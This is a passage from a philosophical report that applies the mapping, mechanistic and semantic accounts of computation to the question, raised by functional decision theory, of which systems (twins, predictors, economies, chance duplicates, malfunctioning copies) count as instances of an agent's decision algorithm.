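Piccinini accepts the master argument as far as its third premise. He agrees that something outside the device helps to determine which automaton matters, but he denies that it has to be content. He thinks it is enough to look at what the device does for the system around it. The relevant surroundings extend only to the keyboard and display in an artificial computer, and to the sense organs and muscles in an animal.

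Suppose that P controls a robot's arm, which moves when P's output is high and stays still when the output is medium or low. Because the arm responds the same way to medium and low voltages, we can conclude that P computes AND without asking what the voltages represent.

Shagrir answers by changing the arm. Now a high output moves it a long way, a medium output moves it a little, and a low output leaves it where it is. P computes AND if only a large movement counts as moving, and OR if a small movement counts too. The arm's behavior is therefore ambiguous, as the gate's was. What the arm reaches may be ambiguous too. Perhaps only the large movement reaches the apples on a table, but perhaps the small movement reaches the small apples.

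Piccinini could say that the arm has three positions and that P therefore computes a function with three values. He has suggested that computing systems usually perform the task that exploits all their functionally different inputs and outputs. This answer seems natural if the arm makes use of all three positions, but less so if the medium position is an accident of the motor and nobody's goals depend on it. Piccinini's theory can distinguish these cases because it ties functions to contributions to an organism's goals, so the graded arm doesn't refute him. It does show that proximity to the device doesn't determine which function the device computes.

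Fresco also counts the environment outside the system as part of the surroundings. He calls Piccinini's strategy "short-arm", because the inputs and outputs lie within the system, and his own "long-arm", because they may be things in the environment. His example is a part of a rodent's brain that receives two signals. One is orexin, a hormone that rises when the animal needs food. The other comes from the eyes and indicates something that looks edible. The output, if strong enough, makes the animal look for food.

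Fresco suggests that for a hopping mouse, searching is likely to be worth the energy only if the animal is hungry and food is in sight, so the mechanism computes AND. A golden hamster hoards food, so it gains by searching if it is hungry or if food is in sight, and the mechanism computes OR. Evolution selected the mechanism for a different job in each animal. He adds that the inputs are the seeds themselves, not just light of the kind that seeds reflect.

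The example is less helpful than it looks. If a strong signal means "go" in both animals, then the mouse's mechanism gives a strong output only when both inputs are strong, and the hamster's gives one when either is. These are different gates, which an anatomist could tell apart without knowing anything about seeds. A single three-range gate like P could do both jobs if medium signals counted as positive in the hamster and not in the mouse. But then the difference would lie in how the rest of each brain treats medium signals, and Piccinini's short arm would include that. Fresco may be right that the inputs are seeds, but this doesn't tell us whether the mechanism computes AND or OR.

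Fresco addresses the three-range gate directly with the example of a howler monkey. Depending on how hungry it is and how much food a tree holds, the monkey stays on the ground, makes a medium climb to the leaves, or climbs to the canopy, where most of the ripe fruit grows. Fresco counts both climbs as movement, so the mechanism computes OR. He calls this only a partial reply, because in one row of his table a monkey that isn't hungry makes a medium climb towards a tree full of fruit, which makes little sense if the fruit is at the top. A deeper difficulty is that one could just as well ask whether the monkey reaches the canopy. The medium climb is then grouped with staying on the ground, and the mechanism computes AND. Knowing what the climbs are for might settle which function it computes, but both climbs are for food, since the monkey eats leaves as well as fruit.

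Fresco also considers whether his long-arm strategy is itself a semantic account. On a permissive theory of representation, such as Ruth Millikan's, a state whose function is to send an animal towards seeds represents food. On stricter theories, an animal represents a thing only if the animal can track it through several cues, and the rodents' mechanism uses only one. So whether the strategy avoids appealing to content depends on which theory of content one accepts.

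Shagrir poses a related dilemma for Piccinini. If content and function always select the same automaton, function may *explain* content, but that is no objection to the semantic view, which allows content to have a non-semantic explanation. The other possibility is that they sometimes select different automata. Suppose that medium and high outputs of P both stand for oranges and low outputs for apples, while the arm moves only when the output is high. Grouping the outputs by content puts medium with high and gives OR. Grouping them by their effect on the arm puts medium with low and gives AND. Shagrir says that we need OR to explain how the system sorts fruit, and that computational explanations in neuroscience often explain tasks of this kind.

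That is true, but the example contains two things to explain. OR explains how the fruit is sorted, AND explains how the arm moves, and the gate implements both. The example gives no reason to call one of them *the* computation unless we have already decided that sorting matters more. The table shows what each view implies about two pairs of gates and what each relies on when a device has two groupings.

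| View | Electrical and hydraulic AND gates | P used as an AND gate, and an ordinary AND gate | What selects a grouping of P |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dewhurst | Different | Different | Nothing, since all three ranges stay separate |
| Coelho Mollo | Same | Different, if P's three classes all matter | Nothing, with the same qualification |
| Fresco and Miłkowski | Same | Different | Nothing, since P has three digits |
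| Piccinini | Same | Same | What the surrounding system does with the output |
| Fresco | Same | Same | What the device is for in its environment |
| Shagrir | Same | Same, if the contents group P's voltages as AND requires | Which voltages share a content |

### Shagrir and Egan on external causes

Shagrir and Egan have recently debated whether causes outside a device can determine which function it computes, a role Shagrir assigns to content. Their example is the two-range gate that computes OR in one robot arm and AND in another. Shagrir holds that this difference depends on facts outside the gate, and that these are facts about what the voltages represent.

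In *Author's Reply to Oron Shagrir*, Egan accepts that external facts are relevant but denies that they are semantic. She calls them "straightforwardly causal facts" about how the sensors' voltages affect what happens. How the gate responds to a given voltage is an internal matter, determined by its causal organisation. Once its behaviour under each combination of voltages is specified, she says, its computational description is fully determinate. The causal facts may encourage us to describe the gate as representing pressure, but that description is a gloss and doesn't explain why the arm moves.

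Egan seems to be right about the robots. In one, pressure on a sensor raises the voltage and a high output moves the arm, while in the other, pressure lowers the voltage and a low output moves the arm. An engineer could discover this with a voltmeter and then predict, without using the word "represents", that one arm will move when either side is under pressure and the other arm only when both sides are.

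It is less clear that this rescues Egan's own account of computation. If the computational description covers only how the gate behaves under different voltages, it leaves out whether the gate computes AND or OR, much as on Dewhurst's account. But Egan holds that a computational theory specifies the mathematical function a system computes. Shagrir warns that anyone who leaves the interpretation of the voltages out of the theory must treat mathematical content as a gloss too. Egan could include the wiring of the sensors and the arm in the theory, as Piccinini does. Or she could let the function depend on the purposes of an explanation, much as Curtis-Trudel holds that a system has a unique computational identity only relative to a labelling scheme. Shagrir doubts that such a view would be realist enough for her.

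The exchange also concerns only a two-range gate, whose rival descriptions differ in how they label the ranges. Shagrir mentions that physical states can also be grouped in different ways, but his example doesn't involve this and Egan doesn't address it in her reply. Her strategy does extend to gate Q if the next component responds to medium voltages as it does to low ones. That is a causal fact about the next component, and given that fact, XOR describes what Q contributes to the machine. If the next component responds differently to each of the three ranges, causal facts favour keeping the ranges separate over either grouping, and someone who wants to predict the machine's behaviour has good reason to keep them separate.

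## The accounts applied to twins, predictors and accidental copies

Philosophers developed their accounts of computation to explain what laptops and brains do, so none of the accounts comes with a test for an agent's instances. It is fairly easy to turn them into tests, though, and doing so gives four rules:

- *Mapping.* A system is an instance if its states map onto the agent's decision function and the links between those states are causal or, on Anderson and Piccinini's stricter version, robust.
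- *Mechanistic.* A system is an instance if its teleological function is to follow the rule that pairs the agent's inputs with her outputs.
- *Wide content.* A system is an instance if it computes her function using states that stand for the same things in the world as hers do.
- *Mathematical content.* A system is an instance if her decision function is the mathematical function that models its causal organisation.

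Except where the text names a source, the verdicts below are this report's own.

### Twins

Suppose the agent's opponent in the twin prisoner's dilemma is a computer simulation of her brain. The mapping rule counts the simulation as an instance if the mapping ignores enough detail. In an essay about consciousness on his website Reducing Suffering, Brian Tomasik observes that a functional description can be detailed enough to include the interactions of single molecules, in which case only biological neurons would satisfy it. The mechanistic rule avoids this problem because it requires medium-independent vehicles, although Maley doubts that anyone has shown the brain's vehicles to be medium-independent in the relevant sense. The mathematical-content rule easily includes the simulation, because one function can model the causal organisation of both a chip and a brain.

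The wide-content rule has a problem even when the twin is another human in the next room. When the agent thinks "if we both cooperate, I get $1,000,000", "I" refers to her, but when her twin thinks the same words, it refers to the twin. Strictly, then, their thoughts about their own winnings never have the same wide content, so no twin is ever an instance. A defender could match the two uses of "I" by their shared role, which is to pick out whoever is thinking. But that role isn't wide content, so the defender would be matching the thoughts by something else.

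The problem with the wide-content rule is clearer when the twin lives in a different environment. A and B are physical duplicates who will make the same choice, but A lives among water and B among twater. If each follows FDT with the wide-content rule, each treats the other's choice as fixed, defects and gets $1,000, when they could have had $1,000,000 each by cooperating. The mapping and mathematical-content rules include B because her causal organisation is the same as A's. Piccinini's version of the mechanistic rule also includes her, but Fresco's long-arm version allows inputs outside the body, so it might count water and twater as different inputs and exclude her.

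### Predictors

In the earlier example, the predictor's computer prints "two boxes" when the simulated agent takes one. The printout differs from the agent's answer only by relabelling, so the computer is an instance of the agent's algorithm under the mapping, mechanistic and mathematical-content rules. If the predictor knows the notation, the agent takes one box.

But suppose that the predictor bought the computer second-hand and reads its printouts literally. If the agent's function returns "one box", the computer prints "two boxes" and the predictor leaves B empty. If the simulation is right 99% of the time, taking one box is now worth $10,000 on average and taking both is worth $991,000, so the agent should take both. The computer works as it did before and is just as much an instance. To decide what to do, the agent therefore needs to know both that something is an instance and what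 its output leads to. The wide-content rule combines these two facts. If a printout stands for whatever the predictor takes it to stand for, the computer returns the agent's answer for a predictor who knows the notation and the opposite answer for one who doesn't.

Other predictors reason about the agent without copying the agent's steps. A CDT agent facing Newcomb's problem calculates the expected value of each option, but taking both boxes always comes out $1,000 ahead. Yudkowsky and Soares note that the predictor can easily follow this argument, so the predictor can work out the agent's choice without calculating either value. This shortcut gives the right answer for every ordinary version of Newcomb's problem, and perhaps no answer to any other question about the agent. On those versions, the predictor computes the agent's function by a different procedure. The mapping and mathematical-content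 rules can count the predictor as sharing the agent's algorithm if they require a match only on those versions.

The result on the mechanistic account is less clear, because a predictor's job is to get the agent's choice right, which isn't quite the same as returning the output of the agent's function. If the agent decides on one box but her hand slips and she picks up both, a predictor who expected one box has failed at that job despite working out the function correctly.

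A semantic account suits this predictor better, because the predictor's model is about the agent. This explains why a shrewd mental picture of the agent and a full simulation of the agent seem relevant in the same way, even if they have no steps in common. But the agent's own thoughts are about boxes and money, so a rule that required the same content would exclude the predictor. The rule would have to include any system that either computes the agent's function or models the agent.

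Modelling an agent is too lax a criterion for sharing her algorithm. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill imagines a predictor who knows only that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both. A table that pairs nationalities with choices represents something about the agent and mirrors a real relation between nationality and choice, so using it might well meet all three of Shagrir's conditions for computing. To exclude this predictor, the criterion must also require that the model mirror the relation between the agent's beliefs and her choices.

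MacAskill thinks most realistic predictors would resemble this one, and that FDT would therefore usually recommend taking both boxes and lose much of its motivation. In the comments, Demski replies that FDT's defenders may not want to take one box against such weak predictors. He adds that the agent's decision might still be linked to those of some other Scots. If a tenth of Scots, including her, take both boxes because of a fairy tale they read as children, then when she imagines taking one box, she should perhaps imagine that the whole tenth does too. That might not be enough to change what the predictor believes about Scots.

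### The economy and the chance duplicate

None of the four rules counts the economy as an instance if its states match the agent's function only when relabeled freely. The mathematical-content rule gives the weakest grounds for excluding it, because it relies on Egan's view that an interpretation must explain something.

The harder case is an economy that has the right structure, including the right transitions for inputs it never receives. The mapping and mathematical-content rules count it as sharing the agent's algorithm. Tomasik accepts a similar result about minds, using an example from the philosopher Ned Block. He writes that on a liberal enough view, the economy of Bolivia has a very small chance of sharing a person's algorithm.

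Including the economy is less alarming than it sounds, because an economy that computed the agent's function for somebody else's beliefs and observations would not be computing the value she is about to settle. Even if her input took only 100 bits to write down, which is far too few, an economy that took on a random input every second would reach hers about once every $4 \times 10^{22}$ years.

The mechanistic rule excludes this economy because computing the agent's function isn't what the economy is for. The wide-content rule excludes it because prices aren't about her boxes. Neither reason concerns whether the economy's behaviour depends on her function, though most people will welcome the verdict. If some predictors noticed the match and began using the price of copper to forecast her choices, the match would contribute regularly to somebody's goals, so on Piccinini's theory the economy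 might acquire the function of computing her decisions. An agent who cared about the national income would then have to leave the economy out of her reasoning before the predictors noticed and include it afterwards, although the price of copper matched her choices equally well throughout.

A duplicate formed by chance raises the opposite problem. Suppose molecules happen to form an exact copy of the agent in the next room, a minute before the prisoner's dilemma begins. The copy has the same apparent memories and beliefs, and she will make the same choice. The mapping and mathematical-content rules include her. Whether the wide-content rule includes her depends on the theory of content. If a word stands for dollars only because of a history of dealings with dollars, the copy's thoughts aren't about money, and the rule excludes her.

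On the mechanistic account, whether an accidental duplicate computes depends on the theory of functions. A standard theory ties functions to evolutionary history. Fresco imagines a surgeon who moves the food-seeking part of a mouse's brain into a hamster. On the standard theory, that part may have to keep the function it had in the mouse, whatever it now does for the hamster, and the brain of an accidental duplicate, which has no such history, has no functions. Piccinini's theory seems more likely to assign the duplicate functions, but as Fresco describes the 2015 version, the organism must belong to a biological population, and it isn't obvious that a creature with no parents belongs to one.

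Fresco also considers theories in which trial-and-error learning can create functions. On those theories, the duplicate would start with no functions and acquire them over weeks or months. Her experiences would diverge from the agent's during that time, so she would begin to qualify as an instance at about the time her choices stopped matching the agent's.

The duplicate has the same apparent memories as the agent, so neither can tell which one she is. If functions require a history, each would have to take seriously the possibility that she computes nothing and has no decision function to choose an output for, even though both get $1,000,000 if both cooperate.

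### An instance that malfunctions

The mechanistic rule handles malfunctions best. Yudkowsky and Soares hold that the outputs of two calculators must be equivalent "insofar as the calculator made no errors". This assumes that adding badly differs from correctly computing something else, and the mechanistic rule bases that distinction on a system's teleological function. Under the mapping and mathematical-content rules, a permanent fault, such as an adder's wire that is always slow, can't count as an error. The wide-content rule can count misrepresenting the world as an error, but a twin can reason badly without misrepresenting anything.

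Once the agent knows how often her twin errs, errors are easy to take into account. Suppose that the twin does the opposite of what their shared function requires with probability $\varepsilon$, and that the agent herself doesn't err. Cooperating is better on average if

$$1{,}000{,}000(1-\varepsilon) > 1{,}000 + 1{,}000{,}000\,\varepsilon,$$

which holds whenever $\varepsilon$ is below 0.4995. So she should cooperate even with a very unreliable twin. If the twin *always* does the opposite, she should defect, and it makes no difference whether she calls the twin a hopeless instance of her function or a perfect instance of the opposite one.

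The standard of correctness matters more when she has no record of how often they match. If she knows that an engineer built a machine to compute her function, and that careful inspection found only a rare fault, she can estimate $\varepsilon$ without watching the machine make decisions. She also needs the standard for herself, since she might decide to cooperate but press the wrong button.

But it is doubtful that a human brain has a function as specific as this. The brain has no blueprint, as an adder does, and its contribution to survival doesn't obviously favour FDT's equation over a rule of thumb that differs from it only in Newcomb's problem. MacAskill writes that he doesn't run CDT, EDT or FDT, that his brain couldn't handle the calculations, and that he mostly follows rough heuristics. If other people are like him, the mechanistic account gives a clear standard for machines built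 to follow FDT but a very vague one for people.

### Gate Q as a decision-maker

Suppose a machine uses the three-range gate Q to decide whether to cooperate. It cooperates if Q's output is high and defects if it is medium or low. It plays against two other machines that receive the same input voltages, and each of them cooperates whenever its own gate returns 1. One has an XOR gate that counts only high voltages as 1, and the other has an OR gate that counts medium and high voltages as 1.

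Q implements both XOR and OR, so under the mapping rule both opponents seem to share a function with it. But the XOR machine makes the same choice as the Q machine for all six combinations of voltages, while the OR machine matches it for only three. With two medium inputs, for example, the Q and XOR machines defect and the OR machine cooperates. If the designers rewired the Q machine to also cooperate on medium outputs, it would match the OR machine every time and the XOR machine only half the time.

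The mechanistic rule handles this well, because it depends on what the rest of the machine does with Q's output. The mathematical-content rule does too, if the theory includes the wiring. The wide-content rule could go wrong if the designers let medium voltages stand for cooperation but the machine defects when it gets one, because grouping the voltages by content would then differ from grouping them by behaviour.

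The mapping rule gives the right answer if the agent applies it to the whole machine instead of the gate. Cooperating and defecting are different acts, so the agent cannot regroup the outputs. Counting medium input voltages as 1 then fails as well, because two high inputs and a high with a medium would both be 1, 1, yet the machine defects in the first case and cooperates in the second. This leaves only XOR. Some machines will still be indeterminate, such as one whose acts come in degrees, but an agent choosing between taking one box and taking two can avoid much of this indeterminacy by including the choice in the mapping.

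### The whole function, the algorithm or the single output

An agent could require more than a shared function, or less, before counting another system as running her algorithm. Yudkowsky had to decide how much to require in his earlier theory, timeless decision theory. In *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* he advises choosing as though one controlled the output of one's computation and of "all other instantiations and simulations of that computation". A reply under the LessWrong post *what program are you* explains that this computation is a single equation for choosing acts, not the agent's whole brain. An agent and her twin can therefore have different tastes in music, unless those tastes affect the inputs to that equation.

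She does not even need the predictor to share her whole function. A predictor may know exactly how she chooses between boxes without knowing how she chooses between sandwiches. Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* describes programs with looser logical relations to the agent's own. One matches the agent's output on every input, another returns only the first bit of that output, and another matches it on some subset of inputs. These looser relations help with near-copies. Bentham's Bulldog asks whether changing his algorithm would change his brother's, or whether changing one version of an AI model's would change the next version's. If the whole functions have to match, the answer is almost always no. But two brothers might share a function over a limited range of simple decisions even if they differ everywhere else.

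The range can't shrink to a single output, though, because then nearly anything with two states could be an instance. Bentham's Bulldog describes a gene that correlates 99.9% with taking both boxes. One predictor looks for the gene. Another runs a simulation of the agent that happens to be wrong in exactly the cases where the gene is. Each puts $3,000 in one box if it predicts that the agent will leave the other, which holds $1,000. Under FDT, the agent should take both boxes if the predictor uses the gene, but only one if it uses the simulation. He finds this very implausible, because the two methods always give the same prediction.

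The gene and the simulation give the same prediction only in the problem as he poses it. If the sure $1,000 became $3,000, the agent would gain nothing by leaving it and would take both boxes. An accurate simulation would change its output too, but the gene would stay the same. Telling the two methods apart therefore takes a range of related problems rather than a single output. His objection still has some force, because the agent knows that the gene and the simulation agree in the problem she actually faces, yet when she considers the option she will reject, FDT has her imagine a case where they probably disagree.

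The inputs included in the range also matter. MacAskill's best-known case against FDT, in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, involves two open boxes, Left and Right. Taking Right costs $100. A long-dead predictor simulated the agent and put a bomb in Left if it expected her to take Right. The predictor errs once in a trillion trillion times. The agent sees a bomb in Left. According to MacAskill, FDT still recommends that she take Left and burn to death, because if her function returned "Left", the simulation would have returned it too and there would be no bomb.

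One commenter asks what the simulation was shown. If it was shown an empty box on the left, it computed the function for a different input, and she can take Right without contradicting it. If it was shown a bomb there, it computed the function for her own input, and MacAskill's objection stands. The simulation shares her whole function in both cases, so a rule based only on whether the whole function is shared would not distinguish them.

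A prediction can be about an input the agent never receives. In a version of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes, the predictor fills box B only if she expects the agent to leave box A behind on seeing both full. An agent who sees B empty has a different input from the one the prediction was about. Yudkowsky and Soares say in a footnote that they prefer a version of FDT that chooses policies, which assign an act to every observation. Under that version, an instance has to match the agent even on observations the agent may never make.

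Requiring the same algorithm is usually too strict, since it excludes the predictor with the shortcut and perhaps the twin whose chip reaches each answer differently. But a system's steps affect when it errs. Suppose the agent and her twin each fail to compute their function 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, their choices match 82% of the time. If the failures come from a flaw in a shared algorithm, so that both fail on the same inputs, their choices always match. An agent who knows she reasons imperfectly therefore has a reason to care about algorithms, even though only a function appears in her equation.

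Tomasik describes a program that falls between the two, made by taking a complex program and deleting every branch it doesn't use on a given input. The shortened program performs roughly the same operations on that input as the original, so he doubts that the deletion could make it less conscious. For FDT, the shortened program matches the agent on this input and stops matching when the payoffs change. But whoever shortened it had to find out first which branches the original would use, so its output depends on the agent's function through that person's work, as the scribe's note depends on the calculator in Paris.

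The four rules suggest different grains of comparison, but don't settle on one. Chalmers's version of the mapping rule compares a system's parts, so it comes close to requiring the same algorithm. The mathematical-content rule compares functions over whatever inputs the theorist includes. The mechanistic rule covers the inputs a system is supposed to handle, which works well for a calculator and less well for a brain. Content can distinguish a thought about boxes from a thought about sandwiches, but it doesn't determine how many such thoughts two agents must share.

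### Combining the accounts

None of the rules meets all five requirements. The mapping rule excludes rocks, includes most of the systems it should, and doesn't depend on what the agent ought to do, but it provides no way to identify a lasting fault. The mechanistic rule does, but it may exclude the chance duplicate. The wide-content rule excludes too many twins and is only as determinate as the theory of content behind it. The mathematical-content rule includes the twins but needs something else to limit interpretations and identify errors.

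Anderson and Piccinini already combine robust mappings with teleological functions. If an instance needs both, the chance duplicate may still not count as one. If the mapping alone decides what counts as an instance, and functions serve only to identify errors in systems that have them, she does count. There would then be no standard for judging her mistakes until her brain acquired functions, which seems tolerable. A system with a lasting fault would also need a basis for counting as an instance, perhaps that its designers built it to bear the mapping or that it bore the mapping before it broke.

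Tomasik combines the accounts differently, by accepting every interpretation of a physical system and giving each a weight. An interpretation gets more weight if it is simple, if the system's transitions are reliable, and if the system would also have followed the branches it didn't use. One option he suggests is to make the weight proportional to $2^{-K}$, where $K$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that translates the system's states into the computation's. He wants the weights for ethics, but an FDT agent could also use them. If an interpretation of the economy needed a program 45 bits longer than an ordinary simulation's, its relative weight would be about one in 35 trillion, and the annual output of the United States would count for less than a dollar.

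Weights would also help with another of MacAskill's objections. He imagines making a lesion-like process gradually more complicated until it becomes a predictor. At some point FDT must switch from two boxes to one, and he finds it implausible that a tiny physical change could matter so much. Demski replies that every theory of expected utility has such points, since an act worth 0.999 loses to an act worth 1. The reply works better if being an instance is a matter of degree. Let $w$ be the probability that the prediction varies with the agent's function, with the usual 99% accuracy if it does. Taking one box is then better by

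$$980{,}000\,w - 1{,}000$$

dollars, so the advice switches when $w$ is about 0.1%. At that point the two options are equally good, and she loses almost nothing by being slightly wrong about the process. This treats a degree of implementation as a probability of dependence, however, which would need an argument of its own.

Tomasik himself describes problems with the weights. Rewarding simplicity favours trivial computations. A version based on Bayes' theorem, which also rewards a computation for predicting the system's exact physical states, might favour the laws of physics over any computation a brain could share with a laptop. He regards the choice of weights as partly up to us. That may be acceptable in his kind of ethics, but an agent who could set the weights as she liked could also determine what FDT recommends, which violates the independence requirement.

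A similar suspicion applies to any combination that someone adopts because it gives the right list of instances. The suspicion is weak for Anderson and Piccinini's division of labour, because they developed it for laptops and brains. It is stronger for the rule that a system counts if it computes the agent's function *or* models her. Each half of that rule has independent support, but nobody would join them except to make FDT's predictors qualify.

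Letting the mapping alone decide the case of the chance duplicate falls somewhere in between. The reason for this rule is that her choices match the agent's. A defender of CDT could accept that reason as readily as anyone, so the rule isn't a disguised argument for taking one box. But we already had to know that the duplicate's choices match to see that the rule gives the right verdict. The more we adjust a rule to fit such knowledge, the less the agent can learn from it.

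In the table, "yes" means that the rule counts the system as an instance.

| Case | Causal or robust mapping | Mechanistic | Wide content | Mathematical content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twin on different hardware | Yes, unless the grain is too fine | Yes, if the brain's vehicles are medium-independent | Only if "I" counts by its role | Yes |
| Predictor's model in another notation | Yes | Yes | Depends on how the predictor reads it | Yes |
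| Predictor who reasons by a shortcut | Yes, over the problems it covers | Unclear, since her job is to predict | No, though her model is about the agent | Yes, over the problems it covers |
| Economy that matches only by free labelling | No | No | No | No, if an interpretation must explain something |
| Economy that really has the structure | Yes | No, until people use it for this | No | Yes |
| Duplicate formed by chance | Yes | Depends on the theory of functions | No, if content needs a history | Yes |
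| Twin in a different environment | Yes | Yes, unless inputs can lie outside the body | No | Yes |
| Instance that malfunctions | Only if the fault is temporary | Yes | Only with help from functions | Only if the fault is temporary |
| Machine that cooperates when Q's output is high | Shares XOR, if the mapping covers the whole machine | Shares XOR | Depends on what the voltages stand for | Shares XOR, if the theory includes the wiring |

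## Whether the decision theorist can do without an account of computation

All four rules test whether a system computes the agent's function. But an FDT agent wants to know what else would be different if her function returned a different answer, and she may be able to find that out without a theory of computation.

### A twin who does the opposite

Suppose the agent and her twin each press a red or a green button. The agent gets $1,000,000 if her twin presses red, plus $1,000 if she presses red herself. The twin reasons exactly as the agent does, but a crossed nerve always makes her press the button she didn't choose.

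A CDT agent presses red, because red pays $1,000 more whatever the twin does. The twin then presses green, and the agent gets only $1,000. If she presses green instead, the twin presses red and she gets $1,000,000.

In this case the agent and her twin never produce identical results, unlike the implementations that Soares and Levinstein describe. If she looked only for systems that give the same answers as she does, she would overlook her twin, treat the twin's choice as fixed and press red.

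A third button makes it harder to maintain that the twin computes the agent's function with the labels exchanged. Suppose the twin presses green whenever the agent's function returns "red", and red whenever it returns "green" or "blue". The agent should still avoid red, even though no exchange of labels turns one function into the other, since two of her answers correspond to one of her twin's.

So computing the same function is only the simplest kind of dependence. FDT's equation allows other kinds, because the graph can contain an arrow for any way in which one thing varies with another. But something has to make the arrow correct. In this story, the arrow is correct because the twin goes through the agent's reasoning before the crossed nerve reverses the result, and that is a claim about what her brain computes.

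### Changing the source code

Some defenders of FDT would define dependence by imagining a change to the agent's program. They suggest that a prediction depends on the agent to the extent that it rests on correlations that no choice of program could break. Suppose 99% of brown-eyed people take one box, 99% of blue-eyed people take both, and the predictor looks only at eye colour. A designer could break this correlation by giving a brown-eyed robot a program that takes both boxes, and the predictor would wrongly expect it to take one. A predictor who reads the program itself would still predict correctly.

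The definition seems to cover predictors who never run the agent's function, such as one who has watched her play 100 earlier games and expects her to take one box if she did so in more than half of them. Yudkowsky and Soares's definition already covers this predictor, because the agent computed her function in each of those games and the record of what she did reached the predictor by ordinary causation, as the calculator's output reached the scribe in Paris.

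A commenter on *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* restates functional decision theory in causal terms. If you build an agent knowing that she will face Newcomb's problem, your choice of design causes her to take one box and also causes the simulator to predict that she will. On this account, you work out which agent you should build according to causal decision theory, and the right act in any problem is what that agent would do. Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, asks why the agent can't just suppose that she is the kind of agent who chooses a certain act. Some possible agents do choose it, so she wouldn't have to suppose that a mathematical truth is false.

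These versions work well when the predictor examines the agent after someone has designed her, but badly for twins who have no causal connection. Reprogramming a calculator on Earth does nothing to the alien one. Likewise, if a designer gives the agent a new program, a twin on the far side of the universe keeps the old one, and the two choose differently. By the source-code test, then, the twin's choice doesn't depend on the agent, so the agent should defect. To get FDT's answer, the designer would have to change the program everywhere it runs, and she would need an account of computation to find all those places.

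Some people may be glad to lose the distant twin, because doing so also removes an objection Schwarz raises to FDT. In his case, a man knows having a child would make his life miserable. He believes his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT advised against having children, he would probably not exist, and he would rather exist, so FDT tells him to have the child. Schwarz thinks this is absurd. On the causal version, a change to the son's design doesn't change the father's decision, so the son can remain childless. But the father and the distant twin are both separate systems that run the agent's function, so it is hard to see how a theory could drop one and keep the other.

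Human agents raise a further problem. An engineer can point to the file that contains a robot's program, but we would have to know what program a brain runs before we could say which changes to the brain would change that program and which would only make the person tired or short-sighted.

### Dependence as part of the agent's beliefs

If FDT's imagined worlds are subjective, as Demski suggests, the agent may need only beliefs about which events go together, not any fact about computation. Demski points out that CDT must also get its causal graph from somewhere, and he doubts that this is always the easier task. A robot that repeatedly played the prisoner's dilemma against an exact simulation of itself might find it easier to infer that it controlled the simulation's moves than to work out that the two ran on separate computers.

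That seems right about the robot, but it has only observed that the two moves match. Smoking and the lesion also tend to go together, and FDT is supposed to treat that case differently. Bentham's Bulldog argues in *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* that FDT becomes a version of EDT if the agent simply asks what she would expect if she learned that her function returned a certain answer. For example, if a predictor looks for a gene that makes people take both boxes, learning that her function returns "one box" is evidence that she lacks the gene and that the money is there.

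She could consider only the evidence her answer gives about the outputs of other algorithms. Bentham's Bulldog gives a counterexample to this too, in which an algorithm checks whether people have the lesion and, if they do, damages their health and makes them more likely to smoke. Her decision to smoke is now evidence about an algorithm's output, so she would refrain, although smoking is still harmless. Demski admits the related difficulty that logical induction, a method of assigning probabilities to unproved mathematical claims, has so far yielded only a conditional closer in spirit to EDT's.

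The comparison with a Bayesian's probabilities also fails in an important respect. When people disagree about the chance of rain, tomorrow's weather will settle their bets, but nothing comparable settles what would have happened if the agent's function had returned a different answer. If dependence is only a feature of the agent's model, then of two agents with the same evidence, one could draw an arrow from her function to the predictor's simulation and the other from hers to the economy, and neither would be mistaken. MacAskill's objection then applies to the agent's prior, and it has no answer there yet.

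*Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* tries to discipline these beliefs. Its agent decides in four steps:

1. Work out what CDT recommends and how much it is worth.
2. Search for isomorphisms that probably hold between her own decision process and other parts of the world.
3. For each one, find the best way to choose, supposing that the other process responds accordingly with the probability that the isomorphism is real, and that otherwise the world behaves as CDT expects.
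4. Adopt the best of these if it beats CDT's recommendation, and follow CDT if none does.

If $f$ is the agent's function and $g$ describes the other process, an isomorphism is a reversible relabelling $\varphi$ of inputs and outputs for which

$$g=\varphi\circ f\circ\varphi^{-1}$$

The relabelling can apply to sets of outputs and has to cover only the cases that matter. It therefore handles the opposite twin by swapping red and green, and the three-button twin by treating green and blue as one answer. The agent tests a proposed isomorphism by trying many inputs and looking for one on which the two processes diverge. The gene fails this test because nobody has seen a gene change with a decision. According to the post, no one has proposed an isomorphism with the economy that an agent could understand and exploit.

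This is a good practical answer to MacAskill, but it is close to a theory of computation. An agent who looks for a stable mapping, checks it on new inputs and asks whether the other process would respond is applying something very like the causal mapping rule, though she does not say that a system which passes is computing her function.

### Infra-Bayesian physicalism

Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel propose a formal rule for which computations the physical world contains. They wanted it for an agent who has to find herself in the world that physics describes. The laws of physics don't mention her camera or her memory, so she looks for the places where her own program is running. As Kosoy and Appel explain in *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, the construction has these parts:

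1. $\Phi$ is the set of ways the physical universe could be, over its whole history.
2. $\Gamma$ is the set of "computational universes". Each assigns an output to every program, and most of these assignments are mathematically impossible.
3. A hypothesis $\Theta$ is a joint belief about $\Phi$ and $\Gamma$. It might imply, for example, that the number on a certain screen is the output of a certain program. The belief is "infra-Bayesian" because it can be a set of probability distributions instead of a single one. The agent judges each policy by the worst expected result in the set.
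4. The *bridge transform* adds a third item, a set of computational universes:

$$\Theta \text{ on } \Phi\times\Gamma \quad\longmapsto\quad \mathrm{Br}(\Theta) \text{ on } \Phi\times 2^{\Gamma}\times\Gamma$$

Here $2^{\Gamma}$ is the collection of all subsets of $\Gamma$. The added set contains the computational universes that the physical facts leave open. The transform allows a set only if replacing the actual computational universe with any other member of the set still gives something that $\Theta$ permits. If every member gives a program the same output, the physical facts determine that output, and the program counts as running.

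In an interview with Filan (2022), in *14*, an episode of the podcast AXRP, Kosoy gives the idea in plain words. The universe runs a program if it would look physically different depending on the program's output. If the two outputs would lead to different but overlapping distributions of physical outcomes, the size of the overlap determines how likely it is that the program is running. For a program with two possible outputs, which lead to distributions $P_1$ and $P_2$, the bound is

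$$\Pr(\text{not running})\le\sum_{x\in\Phi}\min\{P_1(x),P_2(x)\}$$

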